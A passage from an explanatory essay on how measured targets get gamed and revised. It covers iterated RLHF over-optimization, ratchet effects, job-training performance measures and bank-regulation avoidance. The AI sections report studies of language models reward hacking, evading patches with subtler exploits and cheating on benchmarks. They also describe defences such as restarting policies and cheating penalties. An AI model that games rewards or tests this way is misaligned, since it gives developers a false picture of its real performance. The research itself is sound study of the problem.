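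If the reward can include J attributes, progress is guaranteed only until J + 1 attributes tie for most sensitive. If it could include only one type, she would be stuck at 6, 6 and 12 hours, because a reward for either news or drama could take hours from the other.

Speed does not matter if the optimizer can hold every omitted attribute constant. At each review, the designer then includes the most and the least sensitive attributes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this process converges to the optimum. In the example, trading news against sport gives 7, 10 and 7 hours, and then trading news against drama gives 8.5, 8.5 and 7, which is already worth 8.98. In practice, it is hard to build a system that holds constant a long list of attributes nobody has specified.

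The guarantees also assume that the designer can see everything she cares about, knows how sensitive each attribute is, and is limited only in what she can write into the reward. By contrast, the government that set the appointments target could not observe its goal directly.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study fixed rewards that depend only on outcomes. They give conditions under which a sufficiently capable optimizer causes a catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about her preferences. In their model, limiting the optimizer's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable outcomes. They also say that developers can typically resolve reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a reward) by modifying the objective, but their theorem does not cover repeatedly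 modified objectives.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

For language models, developers usually fit a reward model to human comparisons of pairs of answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reward model scores each answer, and in the usual version, a one-point lead predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time. Developers then train the language model, called the policy, to produce answers with high scores. As training continues, the policy's answers become less like those that people compared, and the scores become less reliable. Over-optimization occurs when the score keeps rising while the true quality of the answers falls. To limit it, developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. They also collect new comparisons and repeat the process. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning*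 (2026) notes that production systems rarely stop after a single pass.

### Four rounds with a simulated judge

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested whether repetition removes over-optimization. Instead of people, they used a "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters, and treated its scores as the truth. The policy had 410 million parameters and trained against much smaller reward models, with 70 million or 160 million. Each of four rounds had three steps:

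1. The latest policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the gold model chose the better of each pair.
2. The researchers trained a new reward model on the comparisons.
3. They trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps.

They varied three choices, in most cases with eight random seeds for each version:

| Choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | latest round; a fixed-size sample from all rounds; everything | using everything worked best |
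| Reward | latest reward model; average or lowest score of all models so far; one model with averaged weights | little difference among the smaller models |
| Starting policy | original; latest; a blend | restarting from the original was most robust |

With the larger reward models, taking the average or lowest score came close to the results of using all the comparisons.

Over-optimization decreased with each round. In the first round, gold scores became negative once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats from the original. The distance in nats measures how much more likely the policy's answers have become than they were under the original. In a 256-token answer, 200 nats makes each token (a word or part of a word) about 2.2 times as likely on average. By the fourth round, policies that had restarted from the original kept positive scores even beyond 200 nats.

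A reward model trained on all the comparisons also has more data, 4,000 comparisons by the fourth round instead of 1,000. More data reduces over-optimization by itself, so this probably explains part of the advantage. But policies also improved a lot when each reward model was trained on only the latest 1,000, so fresh comparisons help even when the amount of data stays the same.

Gains became small after about three rounds, and some over-optimization remained after four. Four rounds are too few to show whether the process has converged. The three-round limit for dynamic benchmarks comes from a different argument.

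Wolf and colleagues point out that this loop is a case of retraining in which the reward model corresponds to the credit score. However, the convergence theorem for retraining does not apply, because a small change in the reward model can greatly change the policy that maximises it.

### Continuing from an over-optimized policy

When Wolf and colleagues started each round from the latest policy, a better reward model did not undo the first round's over-optimization. These runs over-optimized again in the second round, and their average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Runs that sampled comparisons the same way but restarted from the original policy improved every round.

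This path dependence has at least two likely causes. Long training makes a policy's answers less varied, which leaves later training with fewer alternatives to reinforce. The penalty also measures distance from the start of the current round, so a policy that never restarts can drift further each round.

As a compromise, Wolf and colleagues started some rounds from a blend of the previous starting point and the latest policy. Average scores then rose steadily, but the most over-optimized runs still did not recover. Blending worked better with the larger reward model, and they suspect that it could eventually match or beat restarting. Restarting limits how far the policy can improve, because the policy has to relearn in each round what it had already learned.

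### When retraining keeps the error

Retraining can also settle on a reward model that scores the policy's answers accurately but still pushes the policy in the wrong direction. Suppose an answer of length y, in hundreds of words, has a true value of 4y − y², so the best length is 2. The reward model can only give a fixed credit b for each unit of length, so it cannot represent this function. After training on answers of length y, it sets b = 4 − y, which gives those answers the correct total score.

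The policy starts at the ideal length of 2, and a penalty of (y − 2)² discourages it from moving away. It maximises b·y − (y − 2)², where b·y is the reward model's score, so its new length is 2 + b/2. In terms of the previous length y, this is 4 − y/2. From 2, the lengths run 3, 2.5, 2.75, 2.625 and approach 2.67, where the true value is 3.56, compared with 4 at the ideal length. At 2.67 the reward model scores the policy's answers perfectly, so retraining changes nothing, but its score still rises with length even though longer answers would be worse.

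The policy could stay at 2 if its training accounted for the next refit. Once the reward model has adapted to answers of length y, it scores them at their true value, so the policy would maximise 4y − y² − (y − 2)², which is highest at 2. The policy would then be the leader and the reward model the follower.

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) derive the general version in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*. The leader's reward for an answer is the answer's current score plus a term for how training on that answer would change the reward model. Standard training ignores the second term. In the worst case, the policy exploits errors in the reward model, and retraining on the resulting answers makes those errors worse. Gauthier and colleagues call this alignment collapse.

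The method adds an approximation of the missing term, which lowers the score of answers that the reward model overrates. Calculating this approximation requires knowing the answers' true value. A second version instead compares an answer's scores before and after the latest update of the reward model, and treats a drop as a sign that the model had overrated the answer.

In a simulation with a known goal, the standard policy approached the best answer and then drifted away, while the corrected policy reached it. Collapse was especially likely when the reward model was too small to represent the goal. The researchers then trained a language model with 1 billion parameters for 500 rounds and had another model judge its answers to 817 questions. Ignoring ties, the version that used true preferences beat standard training 63% of the time, and the version that did not use them won 55% of the time.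 The second comparison had ties on almost half of the questions and is weak evidence, with a p-value of 0.029 in a one-sided test, or about 0.057 in a two-sided one.

These findings are compatible with the improvement Wolf and colleagues saw. The best method in Wolf and colleagues' work used all past comparisons and restarted the policy each round. In the simulation by Gauthier and colleagues, the policy continued from where it was, and the reward model trained on only the last 50 samples. Both groups found that larger reward models helped.

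### A bad habit that comes with good answers

Restarting from the original policy helps less if that policy is the source of the problem. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a language model so that its better answers tended to include the word "AI" and its worse ones did not. GPT-4.1 then ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. In pairs that were otherwise similar, it preferred the answer without "AI" 79% of the time.

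In 41% of the resulting comparisons, only the winning answer contained the word, and in 0.1% only the losing one did. The reward model therefore learned to reward the word, and after training nearly every answer contained it, up from 19%.

Hahm and colleagues repeated the process for five rounds, pooling all the comparisons and restarting from the original policy each time. The word spread about as quickly in the second and third rounds as in the first, more slowly in the fourth, and much less in the fifth. But the quality of the answers also improved more slowly in the fifth round.

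They attribute the decline to the new comparisons. The best policy of the previous round used the word almost every time, so both answers in a pair usually contained it. Such pairs dilute the earlier evidence in the word's favour but do not train the reward model to penalise it. If every new pair had been like this, the share of pairs in which only the winner used the word would have fallen from 41% to about 27% in the second round and 14% in the fifth. Dilution may not be the whole explanation, because in a separate test with other data a share of 5% was enough for the word to spread.

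A better reward model may not solve this problem. Hahm and colleagues also used four independent reward models, all of which gave higher scores to answers without the word when the content was similar. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers still increased the use of the word, because the better answers contained it. It is not known whether ordinary training links quality so strongly to an unwanted habit.

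### How far to optimize in each round

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes how the developers of a production chat model used trial and error to set a limit on how far to optimize it for engagement in each round. The reward model preferred version 12 in more than 70% of comparisons, but users' engagement fell. The developers then decided to keep this figure below 65% in later versions, and ideally at 60%.

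The reward model overestimated even successful updates. It predicted that new versions would beat their immediate predecessors in 53.6% to 57.6% of comparisons, while human judges preferred them in only 50.2% to 52.5%. The limit helps developers avoid large errors in the reward model, but it can't correct a poor choice of goal. Engagement is itself a measure, and a chat model might raise it in ways that are bad for users.

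Developers can also revise the reward more often. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) proposes using information from the policy to make small updates to the reward model while the policy is still training. In the television example, this would be like reviewing the schedule after every hour moved instead of every four.

### Repairing one exploit at a time

Sometimes developers can see exactly how a system cheated and repair that flaw. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of repair. Developers need to change what they reward if the reward itself is wrong, or fix the training environment if the reward is reasonable but the system has found a bug there.

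New exploits often follow a correction to the reward function. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) argues that this is structural, because a system tends to shift its gaming to whatever the evaluation does not yet cover. The incomplete-reward model implies the same when a designer adds one attribute and then stops monitoring.

*Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) reports results from repeatedly repairing rubrics, which are lists of criteria for scoring answers. An automated adversary looked for bad answers that scored well, and the system then patched the rubric. After the first patch, the adversary found a new exploit in 247 of 293 cases, or 84%. The system patched these too, but the figures include no third attack, so it is unclear how many of the second patches would have withstood another attack. Repeated repair raised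 the accuracy of the model trained on the rubrics from 50.6% to 53.3%, and from 37.0% to 42.7% on difficult tasks.

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) reports a longer and less encouraging experiment, which simulates a society that closes loopholes as a language model finds them. The researchers extended training from 10 to 100 iterations in five environments. The model kept finding loopholes until the end, although scores levelled off early in most of the environments. A developer who watched only the scores would have thought that the process had settled. Many patches banned the wording of an exploit but left its mechanism intact, so the model could comply with the patch and continue the exploit in a subtler form.

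The design of the environment affects how well patches work. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, a single patch stopped nearly all the original exploits, but the automated attacker BenchJack could still easily find new ones in some benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified. The benchmarks that stayed secure isolated the AI agent from the scoring system, gave the same result the same score every time, and accepted answers only in a fixed format.

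Developers can also penalise cheating in general instead of patching each exploit. *Countdown-Code* (2026) subtracted a fixed amount from the reward whenever cheating was detected during training. Larger penalties reduced cheating even on tests outside the training tasks, from 38% to 15% on one set of programming problems and from 14% to 3% on another. True performance also kept improving. This approach requires a reliable way to detect cheating, which developers may lack for exploits they have not anticipated.

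The starting policy mattered here too. When the researchers removed examples of cheating from the data used to prepare the model for training on rewards, the model hardly cheated afterwards.

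## Targets raised after good results: the ratchet effect

In the previous section, most of the systems in training reacted to a corrected reward only once it was in place, but people often anticipate the correction. A factory manager who knows that the planner will base next year's target on this year's output may prefer an adequate year to a very good one, because a very good year would raise the target. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Bhaskar's *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* traces the idea to studies of Soviet planning from the 1950s, where a factory that met its target could expect a higher one.

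The planner, who sets the pay, is usually called the principal, and the factory, which does the work, is called the agent. The principal wants output that reflects what the factory can really do.

### What foresight does to a bonus

Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, modelled a factory that weighs this year's bonus against the harder targets that follow. In a simple version, the factory earns a bonus of b for each unit by which its output y exceeds the target q, and loses b for each unit by which it falls short. Every year the planner moves the target by a share λ of the difference:

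q(t+1) = q(t) + λ·(y(t) − q(t))

Suppose the factory makes one extra unit this year and leaves its later output unchanged. It earns b now, but next year's target is higher by λ, which costs it λb. A share 1 − λ of that increase carries over to the year after, and so on. If the factory values a payment one year away at δ times the same payment today, the future cost of the extra unit is

b·(δλ + δ²λ(1 − λ) + δ³λ(1 − λ)² + …) = b·δλ/(1 − δ + δλ)

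Subtracting this from b leaves the real reward for the extra unit:

b·(1 − δ)/(1 − δ + δλ)

With δ = 0.9, λ = 0.5 and a bonus of 100, the factory gains 100 now but loses the equivalent of 45 next year and 20 the year after. Its losses over all later years total about 82, so the extra unit is worth about 18% of the stated bonus.

| Share of the excess added to the target (λ) | Share of the bonus left at δ = 0.9 | Share left at δ = 0.5 |
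|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 53% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 67% |
| 1 | 10% | 50% |

A manager who expects to move on soon has a low δ and responds more strongly to the bonus. The ratchet effect is worst for patient, long-serving managers, whom a planner might otherwise prefer.

This revision process settles, but it can settle far from the goal. From any starting target, the incentive is the same every year, so output is too, and the gap between target and output shrinks by a share λ each year. Suppose the cost of each further unit equals the number of units the factory has already made. With a bonus of 10 and a fixed target, the factory makes 10 units. With δ = 0.9 and λ = 0.5, it makes 1.8, and the target also settles at 1.8, so the planner sees a factory that meets its target exactly.

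A planner who knows δ can correct for this by raising the bonus to 55, which brings output back to 10. Revising the target more gently also helps, although the target then takes longer to reflect what the factory can do. Bengt Holmström showed in 1979 that a suitable revision procedure is preferable to a fixed scheme, despite the ratchet effect.

### Able firms that imitate less able ones

Weitzman and Holmström assume that the planner announces a revision rule and keeps to it. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole thought this unrealistic in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (1983). In their model, the planner chooses a new scheme each year, using what the previous year's output revealed about the firm.

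Suppose that half of all firms are able and half are less able. Producing y units costs an able firm y²/4 and a less able firm y²/2. Each unit is worth 10 to the planner, after allowing for the cost of raising public money. The planner pays a bonus per unit and deducts a fixed charge, set so that a less able firm just breaks even. If there were only one year and each 1 of public money cost society 1.5, the best bonus would be 9. This is less than the unit's value of 10 because a lower bonus leaves able firms with less profit.

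Now add a second year, which firms discount by 0.9. An able firm has two sensible options in the first:

| First-year choice | Output | Profit in year 1 | Discounted profit in year 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produce what suits it best | 18 | 40.5 | 0 | 40.5 |
| Imitate a less able firm | 9 | 20.25 | 36.45 | 56.7 |

An able firm that produces 18 reveals its ability, and the planner then raises the fixed charge until the firm only breaks even. If it produces 9 instead, it looks like all the other firms and keeps its advantage for another year. Every able firm therefore produces 9 instead of 18, and the planner does not learn which firms are able.

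The planner can raise the first-year bonus so that able firms lose more by imitating less able ones. Freixas and colleagues prove that there are three possible outcomes. In this example, all able firms still hide their ability at a bonus of up to about 12.1, all reveal it from about 13.4, and only some do in between. Some keep hiding in that middle range because, as more able firms reveal themselves, low output becomes more convincing evidence that a firm is less able. The planner does best at about 12.5, where roughly 61% of able firms reveal themselves. To learn which firms are able, it pays more than the output is worth, and at the end of the year it still mistakes the other 39% for less able firms.

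Laffont and Tirole (1985), in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, find that the problem is worse when ability varies continuously. In their model, a regulator pays a firm to carry out a project and sees the cost, but not the firm's efficiency or effort. They prove that no first-period scheme can make every type of firm reveal itself. If a firm that already does what suits it best acts as if it were less efficient by a small amount d, it loses on the order of d² now but gains on the order of d in the next period. For d = 0.01, that is a loss of about 0.0001 against a gain of about 0.01, so some firms always gain by pretending.

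When firms differ only a little, the regulator can do little better than to give nearly all of them the same cost target. Yet in the case that Laffont and Tirole work out in full, average effort, measured by its marginal disutility to the firm, is the same as it would be with commitment. The regulator sets a target tight enough that the least efficient firms work harder than they would if it knew everything, while the efficient ones meet it easily.

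### A promise not to use the information

In both models the principal would gain by committing to a scheme in advance. In the two-year example, the planner could promise to pay the bonus of 9 in both years, with the same fixed charge, whatever it learns in the first year. Able firms would then produce 18 from the start, and the planner would do about 4% better than the best it can do without a promise. Laffont and Tirole prove that their regulator, if it can commit, should likewise offer the same scheme twice and ignore what it has learned.

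After the first year, however, the planner knows which firms are able and could take away a profit of 40.5 from each of them. The decision-maker who kept seeing data that supported a heavier weight on a manipulable score faced a similar temptation. Freixas and colleagues add practical obstacles to promising not to do this: a new planner may not feel bound by a predecessor's promise, long-term schemes are hard to design, and the planner may later learn things that the promise should have allowed for.

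Limited promises can help too. Laffont and Tirole cite a model by Baron and Besanko in which the regulator promises only to treat the firm fairly in the second period, which lets firms reveal how efficient they are during the first.

### Twenty years of job-training measures

The theory treats the measure, output or cost, as reliable. In practice, agents often also know better than the principal how to influence the measure, and the principal discovers their methods only by using it. Courty and Marschke (2003), in *Making Government Accountable*, describe this process in a US programme that trained disadvantaged adults for work.

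Under the Job Training Partnership Act of 1982, more than 620 local centres ran job training, and those that beat their performance standards received modest budget increases. The Department of Labor wanted training to raise people's earnings above what they would have earned without it. Measuring that effect is slow and expensive. One experiment covering 16 centres took seven years and, by one estimate, cost over $21 million. The department instead judged centres by whether people had a job, and at what wage, on the day a centre closed their case.

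| Period | Rule | Response of the centres |
|---|---|---|
| Before the 1982 act | Centres decide when to close a case | Some unemployed people stay on the books for two or three years after the last contact |
| From the start of the 1982 programme | Centres must close a case within 90 days of the last training service | Centres choose the most favourable day within the 90 |
| From 1990 | The measures cover the three months after closure | Many centres support people until the 13th week, then stop |
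| From 2000 | Six months, earnings before and after training, and satisfaction surveys | Not yet studied in 2003 |

The 90-day rule shows the gaming most clearly. On average, if people had jobs on the last day of training, centres closed their cases that day. If someone found work within the next 90 days, the centre closed the case at once; otherwise it waited until the last permitted day. Courty and Marschke estimate that the employment rate would have been 20% lower if centres had been required to report it on the day training ended.

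Waiting for someone to find a job could also be good practice, so this pattern alone doesn't prove gaming. The timing of closures at the end of the financial year is harder to excuse. Courty and Marschke found that centres well above or well below their standard closed their unemployed cases sooner than centres close to it. Suppose a centre needs an employment rate of 64%. It has closed 100 cases, 65 of them with jobs, and has 10 unemployed people still waiting. Closing those cases now would reduce its rate to 59% and lose it the award, so it holds them over to the next year. A centre with 80 people in work can close all 10, still report 73%, and start the next year without them. A centre with only 45 in work has lost the award anyway, so it may as well close them too.

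The practice probably made the training less effective as well as distorting the figures. The centres that gamed most had the smallest earnings gains per person, which Courty and Marschke attribute to staff time diverted from training. Poorly run centres might both train badly and game more, so there is some doubt about the cause. *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* likewise concludes that strategic reporting harmed the programme's true goal.

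In 1990 the department replaced the measures taken at closure, partly because government auditors had found that these measures favoured quick job placement over lasting skills. It also dropped a measure of cost per person placed. Each centre had a fixed budget, so it could improve that figure only by having more people in work on the closing date, which again favoured quick placement. Sellers of the more expensive classroom courses had lobbied against the cost measure, which may have influenced the decision to drop it.

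Courty and Marschke surveyed centres about the new follow-up measures. Nine of the eleven administrators who answered this part said staff now kept track of people until the follow-up date. Some centres offered childcare, transport or clothing allowances, and staff pressed employers to keep people on until the third month. All said they stopped contacting people after that. Three months of support may well help someone stay in work, but staff had largely shifted their attention from one measurement date to another.

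Centres could also raise their scores by choosing trainees who would have found work anyway, if the measure was how many had jobs afterwards. The standards allowed for some differences between the people centres served, and the 2000 reform compared earnings before and after training. That comparison is also flawed, because people tend to enrol just after their earnings have dipped, and earnings would often recover without training. In *Curbing Creamskimming*, Courty, Kim and Marschke find that stronger incentives to enrol particular groups led case workers to take more people from those groups, but left room for picking the most promising people within each.

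A real ratchet also appeared. In *The Performance of Performance Standards*, Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues (2011) report that pressure to show continuous improvement probably gave agencies a reason to perform worse early on so they could improve later. They also cite a 2002 report in which government auditors found that the need to meet performance levels might be the main factor in deciding who received services, so the reforms of 2000 had evidently not ended selection.

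Courty and Marschke nevertheless read the sequence as learning. Each revision addressed a fault that earlier use had exposed, and a longer measurement period reduces the gain from choosing the right day. They regard the evidence as suggestive, and no series of true earnings gains exists to show whether the measures came closer to the goal. They propose measuring employment on a random date within a long window, so that centres cannot prepare for a particular day.

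### Agents who learn only from the past

A ratchet effect requires an agent that looks ahead. *Contracting with a Learning Agent* (Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2024) instead studies an agent that nearly always chooses the action that would have earned the most over all past rounds. Several common learning methods work this way, including multiplicative weights.

In their example, a success is worth 1 to the principal, who pays the agent a share of it. The agent has three options:

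| Effort | Cost to the agent | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Medium | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| High | 1/2 | 1 |

The best fixed contract earns the principal 1/3 per round, or 400 over 1,200 rounds. The principal can get this by paying slightly more than 2/3 for each success, which makes high effort worthwhile.

The principal can do better by paying that share for 600 rounds and nothing afterwards. By round 600, high and medium effort would each have earned the agent about 100 in total. Once the pay stops, high effort costs 1/2 per round and medium effort only 1/6, so the agent switches to medium. Its running total for medium effort takes another 600 rounds to fall from 100 to zero, and during those rounds the agent works unpaid and succeeds half the time. The principal earns 200 in the first 600 rounds and 300 in the next 600, for a total of 500.

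Guruganesh and colleagues prove that when a project can only succeed or fail, no sequence of contracts earns the principal more from such an agent than one of this form. Weitzman's factory produces too little because it expects the revision, whereas this agent keeps working because its past results still favour effort. In many settings, both sides earn more than under the best fixed contract, because the principal can afford generous pay at first.

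The principal's advantage depends on the agent being a simple learner and on the principal knowing when the relationship will end. A more sophisticated learner also checks, for each action it has used, whether another would have done better in those same rounds. Against such an agent, no changing contract beats the best fixed one. The end date matters because if the relationship ends at round 600, the principal has earned 200, the same as with the fixed contract. If it lasts 2,400 rounds, the agent stops working halfway through, and the principal earns 500 instead of the fixed contract's 800. Guruganesh and colleagues prove that the gain the principal can guarantee shrinks towards zero as the range of possible end dates widens.

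### Evidence from firms and experiments

Workers have long suspected their employers of ratcheting. Laffont and Tirole quote a 1978 account of a traditional belief among workers, "not without some factual basis", that management will not keep paying high piece rates to people who earn far more than the standard.

Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, tested the theory in an experiment and observed substantial ratchet effects without competition in the labour market, but almost none with it, whether market conditions favoured firms or workers. A likely reason is that a worker who can leave has less to fear from showing ability, since another employer will pay for it. A Soviet factory or a regulated monopoly has no such alternative. Laffont and Tirole make a similar point about a model by Holmström, in which employers compete and the agent tries to look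 efficient instead of inefficient.

*The Ratchet Effect* (2024) uses nine annual surveys from 2011 to 2019 and confirms that firms raise targets after good performance. But it rejects the ratchet effect hypothesis, because a higher target discourages effort only if it is also harder to reach, and managers who had done well rated their next target as easier. For example, if a manager's sales rise from 100 to 120 and look likely to stay there, a target raised from 100 to 110 is easier to reach than the old one was.

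The ratings are managers' own perceptions, and a good year may reflect a lasting advantage, such as a better product, that makes any moderate target easy. A manager with such an advantage might still get an even easier target by holding back, and the average rating would not show this. However, the result was stronger where managers had more private information about future performance and where long-term commitments were more credible. This fits the theory's account of commitment, in which a firm that wants managers to show what they can do has to let them keep part of the benefit.

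## Bank regulation and car emission tests: rules, avoidance and new rules

The schemes in the previous section paid people for good results, but regulators more often set limits. A firm that finds a limit costly has reason to look for ways to meet it without changing what it does. The economist Edward Kane studied this in banking for decades. He called the sequence of rule, avoidance and new rule the regulatory dialectic, after Hegel's idea that a thesis provokes an antithesis and the conflict ends in a synthesis, which becomes the next thesis.

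Kane (2011) uses the Basel accords as his example in *Loose Ends in Capital Regulation*. These are international agreements on how much capital banks must have. Capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses first. Basel I, from 1988, set a minimum ratio of capital to assets, with each type of asset weighted by its supposed risk. The ratio is used to measure whether a bank can survive its losses, which is the goal of the rules.

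Suppose a bank has €8 of capital and €100 of loans that count in full, which gives a capital ratio of 8%. If it replaces half of the loans with government bonds that have a weight of zero, the ratio doubles to 16%. EU rules gave zero weight to the debt of every member state, including Greece, so a bank could report a higher ratio while taking on more risk.

Basel II tied some risk weights to credit ratings. Kane writes in *The Inevitability of Shadowy Banking* (2012) that large banks then persuaded rating agencies to overrate packages of loans. He cites a finding that risk-weighted capital did not help predict which banks would need rescue in the 2008 financial crisis, and notes that most banks reported far more capital than the minimum even during the crisis. Basel III followed, and Kane expected banks to find ways around that too.

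### Firms adapt faster than regulators

Kane (1981), in *Accelerating Inflation, Technological Innovation, and the Decreasing Effectiveness of Banking Regulation*, hypothesised that bank managers adapt faster and better, on average, than the agencies that supervise them. The gap widens when markets and technology change faster and less predictably, because firms then respond sooner and regulators respond later.

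His later papers suggest several reasons for the delay. Regulators want to understand a loophole's effects before they close it, and they cannot penalise risks they have not yet identified. Senior officials also serve short terms, which makes temporary fixes attractive.

Kane describes all this in words and says only that someone could turn it into a formal model. A simple version needs three numbers. Changes in technology and markets create n new loopholes a year. Firms start to use each one F years after it appears, and regulators close it R years after it appears. Each loophole is then in use for R − F years, and the average number in use at any time is

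n · (R − F)

| Conditions | New loopholes a year (n) | Firms' delay (F) | Regulators' delay (R) | Loopholes in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow change | 2 | 1 year | 6 years | 10 |
| Faster change, same delays | 4 | 1 year | 6 years | 20 |
| Faster change, with Kane's effect on delays | 4 | 6 months | 8 years | 30 |

While conditions stay the same, the number of loopholes in use settles, although the rules and the loopholes themselves keep changing. It settles at zero only if regulators close loopholes before firms can use them. When change speeds up, avoidance grows more than proportionally, as the last row shows. Kane says that the dialectic has no stationary equilibrium, which in this model means that n, F and R never stay the same for long.

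Regulators may hesitate to close loopholes that have become popular, which Kane compares to a squatter's right. His example is a network that splits a large deposit among many banks, so that deposit insurance covers up to $50 million for a single depositor. More than 3,000 institutions had joined by 2012. Suppose that regulators in the model never close a loophole after firms have used it for seven years. The results in the first two rows don't change, because regulators there act after five years of use. In the last row they would act after seven and a half years, so every new loophole becomes permanent and the total grows by four a year without limit.

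Being slow does not always put a regulator at a disadvantage. In the spam filter example, the slower side could lead by predicting how spammers would react. In Kane's account, however, regulators mostly respond to avoidance that has already happened.

Kane seems to have changed his view of one possible remedy, competition between regulators. In *Regulatory Policy for a Changing Financial Services Industry*, a chapter from the mid-1980s, he argued that having several agencies compete to supervise financial firms was useful because firms would leave slow or inefficient regulators, which would encourage the rest to adapt. By 2012 he was describing how the insurer AIG had placed its riskiest business where its potential regulators were least able to follow it. The US government committed roughly $180 billion to AIG's creditors and trading partners. Competition may shorten regulators' delays,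 but it can also let firms choose the regulator that is slowest to respond.

### Interest ceilings on American deposits

Regulation Q went through a full sequence of rule, avoidance and response. The US Banking Act of 1933, passed in response to the bank failures of the Great Depression, banned interest on current accounts and let the Federal Reserve cap the rate on savings. One purpose was to stop banks from competing for deposits with high rates that they could afford only by making risky loans.

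The caps had little effect while market rates were low. But in 1981, three-month government bills paid about 14% on average, while a bank could pay at most 5.25% on an ordinary savings account. A saver with $10,000 earned at most $525 a year at the bank, compared with about $1,400 from the bills.

Regulators had already removed the ceilings on certificates of deposit (fixed-term deposits) of $100,000 or more between 1970 and 1973. Kane explains that this was meant to help large banks compete with firms that the ceilings didn't cover. It also let small savers avoid the ceilings through money market funds, the first of which started in 1971. If 20 people each put $5,000 in a fund, the fund could buy a $100,000 certificate and pass on the interest, minus a fee. The money often ended up back in a bank, usually a larger one than before, but now earned a market rate.

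| Period | Event |
|---|---|
| 1933 | Congress bans interest on current accounts and authorises caps on savings rates |
| 1970–73 | Regulators remove the caps on large certificates of deposit |
| 1971 | The first money market fund opens |
| 1977–81 | Money market funds grow from about $4 billion to about $186 billion |
| 1980 | Congress orders an end to the remaining caps on savings within six years |
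| 1982 | Banks begin to offer an insured account with no cap, to compete with the funds |
| 1986 | The last caps on savings rates end |

Kane reports that the banking agencies might have preferred to stop the funds' growth, but the Securities and Exchange Commission regulated the funds and opposed giving the agencies the power to do so. The agencies also had mixed interests, because the funds hurt small banks while supplying large ones with money. Kane argues that agencies respond more slowly when an innovation helps some of the firms they supervise and hurts others.

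The timing fits the two-speed model. The first fund opened about a year after regulators began to remove the caps on large certificates, and Congress acted nine years after that. The outcome is less typical of the dialectic, because Congress dropped the rule instead of extending it to the funds. Kane noted in the 1980s that the federal government had abandoned few financial regulations apart from interest ceilings.

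Savings rates in the United States were uncapped again, as they had been before 1933, but the federal deposit insurance introduced by the 1933 act remained. Before that act, a saver attracted by a high rate had to worry about the bank's safety. By the 1980s, brokers were dividing large sums into insured pieces of $100,000 and placing them with many institutions, with little regard for whether those institutions were sound. A weak bank could now attract money by offering high rates, and the government would cover the loss if it failed.

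The money market funds also survived, although the caps that had made them attractive were gone. Investors treated their shares as if they were as safe as deposits, although the shares had no formal insurance, and in September 2008 the government set up temporary facilities to support the funds. The sequence of rules and avoidance had therefore led to a new situation, with problems that the 1933 rules had not been designed for. A regulator who had blocked the funds in 1972, when they were tiny, would have faced much less opposition than one who tried in 1981.

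### A century of banking rules

Albers, Nützenadel and Scheib (2026), in *Has the Regulatory Cycle Weakened*, study a broader pattern in which deregulation encourages risk-taking, risk-taking leads to a crisis, and the crisis brings new rules. They built a ten-item index of banking regulation for 14 countries over the past century, covering both prudential rules, which limit the risks a bank takes, and structural rules, which limit the kinds of business it may combine. The index shows when rules became tighter or looser, so researchers can see what usually follows, including when no crisis occurred.

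They find that deregulation is associated with a greater appetite for risk and with expanding credit. But the response to crises has changed significantly over time, and they conclude that the cycle has weakened. They attribute this to capital now moving freely across borders, which makes it harder for one country to regulate effectively. If a country tightens its rules alone, banks can move the affected business elsewhere.

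The cycle can weaken without regulation settling near its goal. If deregulation still encourages risk but a crisis brings less regulation than it used to, rules can become looser over time. The free movement of capital is only one possible cause of the weaker cycle, and a historical association cannot rule out others.

Other studies find strong re-regulation after 2008. *Financial re-regulation since the global crisis* finds that governments strengthened prudential rules and bank supervision between 2006 and 2015. *Regulation, financial crises and liberalization traps* identifies two peaks of regulation in almost a century, one after the Great Depression and one after the crisis of 2008–09. These findings can be consistent with a weakening cycle, because the average response across 14 countries and a hundred years can be weaker even with one large exception. But they make it hard to argue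 that crises no longer bring new rules.

The economist Jihad Dagher has collected much of the historical evidence for a cycle. Quartz's *Rolling back regulations often comes before a financial meltdown* reports on his study of about 300 years of booms and busts. In a later paper, Almasi, Dagher and Prato (2022), in *Regulatory Cycles*, describe several episodes:

- After the South Sea Bubble of 1720, Britain's parliament restricted the formation of companies with tradable shares. It repealed the restrictions in 1825, at the height of another boom, and a panic followed the same year.
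- In 1927, during a credit boom, the US Congress gave national banks more freedom. After the crash came the act of 1933, which also separated commercial from investment banking.
- Congress repealed that separation before the crisis of 2008 and passed the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2,300-page overhaul of financial regulation, in 2010. It relaxed parts of the new law in 2018.

The authors find similar patterns in Japan, Ireland and Spain. But a history of booms and busts mostly leaves out deregulation that was not followed by a crisis, so it can make the link between deregulation and crises look stronger than it is. The index by Albers and colleagues is therefore a better test, and it supports the first half of the pattern more clearly than the second.

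These episodes are also less regular than the word "cycle" suggests. The British restrictions lasted 105 years, the American separation of commercial and investment banking lasted 66, and Dodd-Frank lasted eight before it was changed. Dodd-Frank tightened regulation again, but with different rules, and it did not restore the separation of 1933. Strategies in matching pennies, by contrast, return almost exactly to where they were.

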